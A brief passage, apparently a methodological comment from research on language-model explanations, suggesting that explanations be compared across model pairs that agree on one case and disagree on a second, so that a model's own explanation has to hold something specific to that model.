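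The comparison between explanations would be more informative if it used mostly pairs of models that agree about the first case and disagree about the second. Reasons that both models would give cannot predict both answers to the second case, so a model's own explanation would have to contain something specific to that model to predict its answer.
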